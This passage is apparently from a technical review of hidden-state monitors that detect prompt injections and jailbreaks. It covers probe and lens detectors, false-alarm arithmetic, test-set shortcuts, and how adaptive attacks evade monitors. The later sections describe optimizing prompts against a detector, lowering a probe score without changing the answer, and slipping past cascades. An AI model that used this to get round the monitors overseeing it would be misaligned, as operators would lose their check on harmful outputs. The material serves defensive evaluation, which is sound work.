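Gupta and Tembey suggest that some signals track whether the model recognizes an injection, and others track how much the injection influences its reply. A blunt demand for hidden instructions is easy to recognize as an attack, so the model can refuse it. A subtler instruction may be harder to recognize and influence the reply more. Signals of recognition would then be strongest for attacks that fail, and signals of influence for attacks that succeed.

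The average scores on Qwen fit this account. PIShield averaged 0.856 on resisted attacks and 0.594 on obeyed ones, while Attention Tracker averaged 0.475 on resisted attacks and 0.808 on obeyed ones. But recognizing an attack may not be what makes the model resist it. Bluntness could make an attack easy both to detect and to refuse, without one causing the other. The Jacobian lens could help test this because, as Barez and colleagues note, the directions it associates with particular tokens are useful for interventions, whereas the logit lens and tuned lens are mainly decoding tools. Researchers could remove the direction for "injection" while a model reads a blunt attack and see whether the model becomes more likely to obey.

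The Jacobian-lens detector may also favour resisted attacks partly for a simpler reason. When a model resists, its reply often mentions the attack, as Gemma's summary of the password conversation did. A lens that reads the first 20 tokens of such a reply may find attack-related words because the model is about to write them. Those words are less likely to appear when the model obeys. The reply's wording can't explain PIShield's results, since PIShield reads only the prompt.

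The exposure probe fits this account less well. Like PIShield, it is a linear probe that reads the end of the prompt and was trained to detect whether an injection is present, yet it was better at finding attacks that the model obeyed. Gupta and Tembey attribute this to the probe reading the state from which the model starts its reply, but PIShield reads nearly the same position. The difference could come from the layers the probes used or from their training data, since the exposure probe was trained on agent turns.

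A probe trained on presence may also track something closer to influence. Dong and colleagues tested 128 statements as possible explanations of what their probes detect, partly by measuring how closely each probe's score followed the model's agreement with the statement. For Gemma-4-31B, the best explanation was that injected instructions might be influencing the planned response, while "Prompt-injection risk is present" ranked 87th. These results are correlations, and the model is larger than the Gemma model in the five-signal comparison, but they show that the label used to train a probe may not describe what the probe detects.

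The choice of attacks may also have affected the comparison. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed ones with an extra directive and kept the versions that worked. These made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks (41%) and 53 of Qwen's 800 (7%), but none of the failed attacks. A detector that reacts to the extra directive would therefore seem to detect compromise. This could help explain why the exposure probe's advantage on obeyed attacks was 0.24 on Gemma but only 0.06 on Qwen. It is less likely to explain Attention Tracker's advantage, which was about 0.25 on both models.

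Successful and failed attacks may also differ in length, source and wording. The study used only two models of similar size and one prompt layout, which marks the external content more clearly than many real prompts do. Gupta and Tembey had to adapt the methods to that layout, so the table isn't a ranking of the original detectors. They call for tests on attacks with nearly the same injected text but different outcomes, to see whether a signal still follows the outcome.

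### Training a detector on compromise

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect the presence of an injection and another to detect whether it compromised the model. They tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four tasks, including translation and sentiment classification. For every attention head, both probes use how the last prompt token divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the data. The presence probe learned to separate clean inputs from injected ones. The compromise probe trained only on injected inputs, labelled by whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

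The presence probe separated clean from injected inputs with an AUROC of 1.000 for every model. When Qin and colleagues used the same score to separate obeyed attacks from resisted ones, the AUROC was only 0.707. The compromise probe reached 0.953. A single probe trained on clean and injected inputs together, with compromise as its label, reached 0.949, so the improvement came mainly from the label rather than from having two probes.

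The probes also used different parts of the model. For summarization with Mistral-Nemo, the presence probe used 7 heads, mostly in shallow layers, and the compromise probe used 149, mostly in middle and deep layers. The difference in number may come partly from the training settings, because Qin and colleagues generally used a much stronger penalty on extra heads for the presence probe. If the difference in depth holds more widely, a monitor of early layers might detect an injection but be unable to predict whether it will work.

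Attention Tracker also had a presence AUROC of 1.000 in these tests, and at its chosen threshold it flagged every attack that Qwen3-8B resisted in sentiment classification. In the Operant AI study, its scores for resisted attacks were much closer to those for benign prompts. Attention to injected text therefore doesn't always mean the model was compromised, and what the score measures depends on the attacks. According to *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), the original evaluation of Attention Tracker used single-turn benchmarks, so it didn't test the method in an agent.

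A detector that looks for disrupted behaviour can miss injections that don't disrupt the model. Known-answer detection, one of the baselines, gives the model a key to repeat and flags an injection if the model fails to repeat it. Its AUROC for detecting the presence of an injection was 0.980 on Gemma2-2B but 0.500 on the Qwen3 models, which kept repeating the key despite the injections. Qin and colleagues conclude that the method measures how easily injections hijack a model. Another of their results complicates this conclusion: with the simplest developer instruction, Qwen3-32B was less robust than Gemma2-2B on the actual tasks. A model can evidently repeat the key in one prompt and obey an injection in another.

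A probe also can't always predict compromise before the reply if the model samples its tokens randomly. When a model obeys the same prompt half the time, the hidden states at the end of the prompt are identical for both outcomes, so the probe must give them the same score. In an agent, the outcome can depend on later turns too. This may partly explain why Dong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure on Qwen3-8B, but only 0.825 to 0.891 for the attack's eventual success.

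### What to do after an alarm

An operator who blocks every detected injection also blocks tasks that the model would have completed correctly. In the sentiment test, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks with the simplest developer instruction and all 500 with each of the two strictest. A perfect presence detector would block all 500 attacks in each case.

The combined detector from Qin and colleagues blocks an input only if both probes flag it. With the simplest instruction, it blocked 12.4% of the attacks the model resisted, and 8 of the 500 attacks got past it and succeeded. With the strictest instruction, it blocked none of the attacks, and none succeeded. Averaged over the six models, it blocked 9.3% of resisted attacks in sentiment classification and 30.7% in translation.

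A resisted injection may still be worth recording, since the attacker could try again with different wording. *DriftNet* (2026) puts failed injections in a separate category, using only the log of an agent's behaviour. It can therefore be used with closed models, but it can detect an injection only after the agent has left a trace in the log.

An operator can use a presence alarm to make the model more careful instead of blocking the input. Dong and colleagues inserted their reminder into the model's reasoning when the exposure probe raised an alarm and for the next three turns. This reduced the success rate of a set of difficult attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% on Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the reminder at every turn worked about as well against attacks, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-8B completed from 65.6% to 54.3%. The model completed 69.1%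 when the probe triggered the reminder.

The experiment shows that a presence detector can prevent compromise without predicting it, as long as a false alarm adds only a few words of reasoning. It doesn't show that recognition alone would have been enough, because the reminder also told the model to ignore the injected task.

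## False alarms and accidental cues in the test data

A false alarm is a minor problem if it only triggers a reminder, but a more serious one if it blocks a request or sends it to a human reviewer. Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms, because most prompts are not attacks.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the benign prompts. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, and the detector flags a fraction $T$ of the attacks and a fraction $F$ of the benign prompts, the share of alarms that are real is

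$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 8% to only 9%, while reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Even at 8%, the alarms can be useful, because a slower, more accurate check would then have to examine about 11,000 prompts instead of a million.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

The AUROC says little about this situation. It equals the detection rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%:

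$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 T(F)\,dF.$$

AUROC averages the share of attacks a detector catches over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. So a detector could catch no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and still have an AUROC of 0.99. It is more informative to set the threshold so that the detector flags a small, fixed share of benign prompts, and then count the attacks it catches.

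In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B and for two guard models that read only the text, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard. The table shows what his detection rates for indirect prompt injection would give on the same million prompts if all 1,000 attacks were of this kind.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Injections caught | True alarms | False alarms | Real share of alarms |
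|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 373 | 3,996 | 8.5% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 20.5% | 205 | 3,996 | 4.9% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 27.4% | 274 | 29,970 | 0.9% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 60.4% | 604 | 29,970 | 2.0% |

The probe's AUROC over all attack types was 0.912, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4% it caught only about a fifth of the injections. It did worse than PromptGuard 2 at that rate and much better than LlamaGuard at 3.0%, so a comparison at one rate may not hold at another.

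Measuring such low rates takes many benign prompts. If a detector flags none of 300 benign prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms. SALO's threshold comes from XSTest, which has only 250 safe prompts.

### Accidental cues and how to find them

Even a low false-positive rate is weak evidence that a detector works if the attacks in the test differ from the benign prompts in some irrelevant way, such as length, position of the added text, prompt layout or source dataset. The detector can then score well by responding to that difference alone. Four controls can expose such cues.

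| Control | What researchers do | Sign of an accidental cue |
|---|---|---|
| Matched templates | Put attacks and benign text in the same layout | The AUROC falls |
| Hard negatives | Test benign inputs that resemble attacks | The detector flags many of them |
| Text-only baseline | Score the same inputs by length, position or word counts | The baseline does about as well as the detector |
| Held-out dataset | Leave one dataset out of training and test on it | Detection gets much worse |

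*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* used the same template for attacks and benign prompts, so layout can't explain its detection results, although differences in prompt length or subject could. Across all attacks, its Jacobian-lens detector had an AUROC of 0.811 on Qwen and 0.711 on Gemma. The study set no thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise.

### An injection probe with an AUROC of 0.998

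In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined what a near-perfect injection probe had detected. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads screenshots and text. They added an injection to one step of each task, placing it in a banner on the screenshot, in the text describing the page's elements, or in a tool result. They trained a separate linear probe for each location. On 20 held-out tasks, the AUROCs were 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool results.

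To find out what the banner probe responded to, Li and colleagues changed the content of the banner but kept its position, font and colour. They scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

| Banner content | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the injection against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
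| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

Each scrambled banner had the same number of characters as the injection but no readable words. The probe separated screenshots with either kind of banner from clean ones equally well and could not tell the two kinds apart, so it had mostly detected a banner with text on it. The meaning of the text may have had some effect, since the injection outscored the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, but there were only five different harmless instructions. The 95% interval for the comparison with scrambled text, 0.33 to 0.65, is also consistent with a moderate difference.

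Before adding these controls, Li and colleagues tested the probe on other harmless banners, which also differed from the injections in colour and length. The probe barely separated these banners from clean screenshots (AUROC 0.537), which seemed to show that it ignored harmless banners. However, poorly matched hard negatives can hide a probe's reliance on an accidental cue such as colour or length.

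For injections in page text and tool results, a baseline classifier had an AUROC of 1.000 using only four numbers: the step's position in the task, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. The last number made this result inevitable, because it is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every injected one. The baseline shows that a classifier can pass this test without using the content of the added text. It doesn't show that the probe relied on length, because the probe saw one prompt at a time and couldn't have computed the difference.

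The probes tended to rate harmless added text as more suspicious than injections of roughly the same length, with AUROCs of 0.355 for page text and 0.362 for tool results.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who reports a high AUROC for such a probe should also report three things:

- the AUROC of a simple baseline built from length and position, on the same data
- the AUROC of the attack against each matched control, as well as against clean inputs
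- confidence intervals that resample whole tasks, because the steps within a task are not independent

If the simple baseline does as well as the probe, or the interval for the scrambled control includes 0.5, researchers should claim only that the probe separates clean inputs from this kind of attack in this dataset, not that it detects malicious content. The protocol is a proposal based on one model and 20 test tasks, and Li and colleagues chose the controls after seeing the score of 0.998.

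### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers often combine several datasets, shuffle the prompts and test on a random part. Cross-validation repeats this until every part has been used for testing. With either method, every dataset appears in both training and testing, so a probe can do well by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. In Fomin's collection of about 105,000 prompts, 11 of the 17 datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts. One of them, Mosscap, consists of attempts to extract a password. All of its prompts counted as attacks and had the same system message about guarding the password, so a probe could classify them correctly just by detecting that message.

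Fomin compared cross-validation with a stricter test, in which he trained a linear probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

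The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The probe on Llama caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It also caught 98.9% of the tool-based injections in InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

More complex classifiers did not help on Llama. A small neural network reached 0.841, and a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder reached 0.838. A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state as a small number of active features. On Gemma, those features gave higher accuracy than the raw hidden states. Among text classifiers built to detect prompt injection, one from ProtectAI caught 8% of indirect injections, and one from Deepset caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

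A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from Llama's final-layer hidden states 89.1% of the time, so the information needed for the shortcut was available. It is less clear how much of the drop the shortcut explains. When Fomin removed the 14 autoencoder features he had identified as shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and he doesn't claim that they cause the drop. Some held-out datasets also contain attacks unlike any in the training data. For example, Mosscap was the only source of password extraction, so a probe trained without it had no examples of that attack. An operator faces the same problem either way, because new attacks won't come from the training datasets.

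Results were much worse when the training data came from fewer sources. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets, but the probes caught at most 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 30.5% of those in HarmBench. A badly placed threshold can't explain all of these misses, because one probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged a larger share of the benign prompts in Dolly, another unseen dataset, than of the harmful requests in AdvBench (5.4% versus 0.4%). Reading the first or middle layer instead of the last didn't solve the problem.

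Fomin's better result on AdvBench may be partly due to HarmBench, which contains similar requests and remained in the training data. When he held out both, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out one dataset can therefore be too lenient a test if a similar dataset remains in the training data.

Wang and colleagues also tried a text-only baseline that counted words and short phrases. Its accuracy was above 95% for most pairs of datasets, so a high score on those pairs is no evidence that a probe uses anything beyond wording. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites. After a further paraphrase changed the structure, the probes flagged at most about 17% of the rewrites from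 AdvBench and HarmBench.

Some of the rewrites may have been in odd English, which the paraphrase would also have corrected, so sentence structure may not be the only cue. The false-positive rate on the safe prompts in XSTest was between 40% and 80%. Yet three of the models, when asked directly, correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The probes' failure on unseen data therefore doesn't mean that the models couldn't recognize harm.

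### Which lessons apply to lenses

These three studies tested probes and other trained classifiers, not lenses. A score computed directly from the logit lens has no trained weights, so it can't learn that a particular system message means an attack. The risk of learned shortcuts is smaller but remains, because people use labelled examples to choose the words, the layers and the direction of the score. They should not use a held-out dataset to make those choices. When a trained classifier takes lens readings as its input, as in the Jacobian-lens detector, Fomin's test applies unchanged.

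A flawed test set affects every score, trained or not. For example, Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy score did worse than chance when JailbreakBench's hard negatives replaced the easier benign prompts.

The logit lens may also return alarming words only because they were in the prompt. Comparing it with a baseline that counts such words in the prompt would show whether the lens adds any information.

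The banner controls would also work for detectors of unusual prediction trajectories. Researchers could replace the injected instruction first with scrambled text and then with a harmless instruction, keeping the length and position the same. If the trajectories look equally abnormal, the detector is reacting to added text.

It is an open question whether lens readings reveal a prompt's source as easily as hidden states do. The scores for a few refusal words contain much less information than a hidden state, so they may carry fewer accidental cues, but they may also lose part of the signal. Training a classifier to identify the source dataset from the readings alone would help answer this.

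### Thresholds after a change of data, model or lens

A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on one set of benign prompts can give a very different rate on another. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probes flagged 0.4% of the general instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in the Enron collection. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets.

Changing the model can have the same effect. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags the top 1%. If a model update raises every attack and benign score by 0.5, the AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%, or about 34,000 false alarms per million benign prompts instead of 10,000. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that further training can change the scale of a model's entropies. Scores based only on rank order, such as Kendall's tau, are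 less sensitive to such changes.

Changing the lens can also make an old threshold useless. In the invented three-token model, a monitor that raises an alarm when the probability of "cannot" exceeds 50% would flag the middle-layer state with the logit lens (74%) but miss it with the Jacobian lens (16%) or the tuned lens (11%). After changing lenses, an operator would need to choose a new threshold using benign prompts from the service itself, and check that the detector still catches enough known attacks.

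## How the monitors hold up when attackers adapt to them

A new dataset or a model update can weaken a detector by accident, but an attacker can also search for a prompt that gets a harmful answer without triggering the detector. The difficulty of this search depends on what the attacker knows.

### What the attacker knows

Most published detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. These attacks require no knowledge of the detector, though the attacker may know a great deal about the model. GCG, for example, requires the model's weights, but in the main tests of SALO it used them only to make the model comply.

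An attacker can also develop a prompt on one model and use it against another, if the two are similar enough for the prompt to work on both. To get past the detector as well, the attacker needs some idea of what kind of detector it is.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes the prompt to evade the detector. An attacker with white-box access knows the weights of both the model and the detector, as well as the detector's threshold. An attacker without this access can still learn from whether the service blocks each attempt.

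Attackers can get white-box access to a logit-lens monitor more easily than to a trained probe, because the lens has no trained weights of its own for the operator to keep secret. Anyone with a copy of an open model can compute the lens's readings exactly, and the operator can hide only the choice of words, layers and threshold.

### SALO under adaptive attack

Hu and colleagues tested SALO, their detector of refusal patterns in the middle layers, against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, the detector and the threshold. The attack used 70 harmful prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and prioritized evading SALO over getting a harmful answer.

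| | Ordinary GCG | Adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that SALO flagged | 98.6% | 84.3% |
| Prompts that got a harmful answer | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| Harmful answers that SALO missed, as a share of all prompts | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The adaptive attack got 11 prompts past SALO instead of 1, but only one of the 11 produced a harmful answer. With so few prompts, the true rate of undetected harmful answers could be nearly 8%. The prompt that succeeded asked for a review of a product that the writer had never used. Hu and colleagues consider this a grey area and argue that SALO's low score correctly reflected the model's lack of resistance, but an operator who forbids fake reviews would still count it as a miss.

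In another case, the attack disguised a request about manipulating financial markets well enough to evade SALO, but the model then answered as if the question were about a programming tool. Hu and colleagues call this semantic collapse and conclude that an attacker can't suppress the refusal signal without erasing the harmful meaning of the request.

The attack on SALO only added text after the request, so the hidden states at the request stayed exactly the same. SALO's score must have fallen because of the added text or the fixed tokens that follow it. The attack therefore defeated the detector without removing the signal at the request.

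The fall in harmful answers may instead reflect how the attack weighted evading SALO against getting a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues tried only one weighting, on one model and with a short search. An attack that gave more weight to the harmful answer might have evaded SALO less often but produced harmful answers more often when it did.

Hu and colleagues list encoded inputs in their abstract among the cases they analyze, but they report no detection rates for them. They say only that SALO may miss a request in a code such as Base64 if the model doesn't decode it, because SALO depends on the model recognizing harm. A model that never decodes the request can't answer it, so the danger is that the model decodes it while writing its reply, after SALO has scored the prompt. Hu and colleagues recommend decoding such inputs first or adding a filter outside the model. They also don't yet know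 whether their way of choosing layers works for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Where Sentinel's 94% comes from

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents a detector called Sentinel. It feeds the last prompt token's hidden states from five to eight layers into a small neural network. The researchers chose layers that separate harmful prompts from benign ones but respond differently to disguises. They claim over 94% accuracy under adversarial attack, including attacks by someone who knows the detector.

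Their own adaptive test contradicts the second part of this claim. A version of Sentinel that read a single layer failed every time, after the attacker had searched for an average of 13 steps. Against the full version, the attack's success rate rose to as much as 58% before the search stalled, which is incompatible with 94% accuracy on those attacks. But Liu and colleagues don't report whether the prompts that evaded detection still produced harmful answers, so the 58% may overstate the danger.

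The 94% figure probably comes from fixed datasets. Averaged over six models, Sentinel's accuracy was 94.8% on SneakyPrompt, 93.4% on I2P and 97.8% on MMA, none of which was written to evade it. SneakyPrompt and MMA contain attacks on image generators, and I2P contains real-world prompts from research on them.

These datasets also resemble Sentinel's training data, which was 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of happy home life. The published precision and recall on a fourth dataset, which has more varied text, imply that Sentinel flagged over 90% of the benign texts for every model. Its accuracy on that dataset was 84%, about the same as if it had flagged every text.

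In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues also required the attack to keep the model's hidden states close to those of a request the model refuses. This attack never succeeded, and they conclude that white-box attacks are effectively infeasible. But a real attacker has no reason to meet this requirement, and the attack often worked without it.

### What Google DeepMind reports from practice

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper compares them with language models prompted to classify the same requests. The findings informed the probes that Google uses in public versions of Gemini.

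The table shows the probe selected for further study, a more sensitive probe and two of the language models. The known jailbreaks are harmful requests disguised with published methods. For the red-teaming prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each request, and an automatic check confirmed that the answers were harmful.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-teaming prompts missed |
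|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| More sensitive probe | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe caught more of the known jailbreaks than either language model but fewer of the red-teaming prompts. It also missed a larger share of undisguised attacks (8.6%) than of known jailbreaks. One possible reason is that published disguises tend to look odd, which may make the probe more likely to flag a prompt.

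An attacker who targeted the selected probe could probably do better than the 42.5%. The researchers tuned the instructions for disguising requests, which raised the success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%, but they used the same prompts to test every classifier.

The miss rate also depends on the threshold, which the researchers set by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. When they counted a false alarm as fifty times as bad, the same type of probe missed 69.6% of the red-teaming prompts, while its false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts fell to 0.2%.

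Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who found that such attacks could bypass most existing defences, and they suggest that preventing this may be impossible.

### Which detectors faced an adaptive attack

The last column below refers only to the attacks listed in the same row. A "no" doesn't rule out an adaptive test elsewhere.

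| Detector | Attacks behind the reported results | Optimized against the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Existing text and image jailbreaks | No |
| Entropy trend | Existing sets of mostly undisguised harmful requests | No, left for future work |
| Tuned-lens trajectories | Injections with one fixed wording | No |
| The five signals in the Operant AI study | A shared set of 2,000 injections per model | No |
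| The probes of Fomin, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues | Existing datasets or fixed injections | No |
| SALO, main results | Prefill, GCG and AutoDAN | No |
| SALO, adaptive test | GCG on 70 prompts | Yes |
| Sentinel, main results | Existing datasets | No |
| Sentinel, adaptive test | A search similar to GCG | Yes |
| Gemini probes | Known jailbreaks and red-teaming prompts | Only partly |

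Nikolenko and colleagues did not test their entropy trend against adaptive attacks, but this matters less than it would for a product because they describe the trend as a diagnostic signal, not a finished detector. SALO, Sentinel and the Gemini probes are all trained classifiers, so their results don't show how well a lens-based score would withstand adaptive attacks.

### Does a harmful answer need a readable trace?

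Some researchers hope that monitors of hidden states will be hard to evade because a model can't give a harmful answer without some internal trace of it. The argument depends on three premises:

- A harmful answer requires certain information in the model's hidden states.
- The monitor reads that information, and not something that merely accompanies it.
- The monitor still reads it correctly on prompts that an attacker has chosen to confuse it.

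An answer almost certainly requires some information. For example, the library's chatbot has to retrieve the murderer's name to reveal it, but it doesn't have to represent the question as forbidden. If the monitor looks for signs of a forbidden question, it detects something the answer doesn't need, so the premise that the monitor reads the required information is false.

The models that Arditi and colleagues studied could give harmful answers without the refusal direction, so a monitor that relies on that direction could miss them. Researchers also showed in 2024 that attackers could evade several kinds of hidden-state monitor while still eliciting the harmful behaviour.

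Suppose a linear probe gives a hidden state $h$ the score $w^\top h$, and the answer depends on $u^\top h$. The smallest change that lowers the score by $\Delta$ is

$$h' = h - \Delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad u^\top h' = u^\top h - \Delta\,\frac{u^\top w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

If $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, the last term is zero and the answer doesn't change. For example, let $h$ be (5, 3), $w$ be (1, 0) and $u$ be (0, 1). Changing $h$ to (1, 3) lowers the score from 5 to 1 but leaves the value that the answer depends on at 3. Even if $u$ and $w$ are not at right angles, some other change to $h$ will lower the score without changing the answer, unless they are parallel.

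This doesn't prove that an attacker can succeed, because attackers choose words and can't set hidden states directly. There may be no prompt that produces the required change. Experiments are needed to find out, and the SALO test is too small to settle this.

A monitor could look for information that the answer needs, such as the murderer's name, but it would then raise false alarms whenever the chatbot used the name legitimately, such as when listing the characters. Kramár and colleagues face a similar problem because requests for help attacking a computer system closely resemble requests for help defending one.

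### Making evasion harder

A monitor that reads several layers is harder to attack. The best evidence comes from Sentinel, where the attack always defeated monitors that read one layer but succeeded at most 58% of the time against those that read several. Liu and colleagues found that changes that lowered the harm score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones. But if the model's answer doesn't depend on the traces the monitor reads, a better search may still find a way past all the layers.

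Retraining can fix a known weakness. One of the Gemini probes missed 87.9% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, and a version trained on such prompts missed 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Attackers, however, adapt to new probes. None of the SALO, Sentinel and Gemini studies reports retraining a detector on the prompts that evaded it and then attacking it again, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

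A limit on queries reduces the number of attempts. Kramár and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to ten attempts per request and told it each time whether it had got past the monitor. This feedback didn't help: repeating the first step from scratch worked at least as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $T$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

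If every attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 95% chance in ten. The true figures would be lower, because some requests succeed much less often than others. Limiting queries also doesn't stop an attacker who has copies of both the model and the detector and can search for a working attack offline.

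How much a second monitor helps depends on how the operator combines the two. If either can flag a prompt on its own, an attack has to evade both. The selected Gemini probe missed 42.5% of the red-teaming prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. If their misses were independent, 8.8% of the prompts would get past both, but if the probe also missed every prompt that Flash missed, 20.7% would. Together, the two could also falsely flag as much as 1.0% of short ordinary prompts. With a detector like the one in *BASIS*, which requires both of its probes to flag a prompt, an attacker has to evade only one.

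Running a language model on every prompt is expensive, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade. The probe, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much, clears prompts that score below $\tau_1$, flags those above $\tau_2$ and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. The chance of missing an attack with probe score $s$ is

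$$P(\text{miss}) = P(s \le \tau_1) + P(\tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \text{ and the language model misses it}).$$

An attacker who can push the probe's score below $\tau_1$ therefore keeps the input from reaching the language model. The cascade saves money on ordinary traffic, but it gives little extra protection against an attack optimized to evade the probe.

A monitor that checked every reply would not depend on the probe in this way. It would also read the harmful answer itself, which an attacker can't leave out but might request in a disguised form. Kramár and colleagues tested only monitors of the input and left probes on the model's output to future work.
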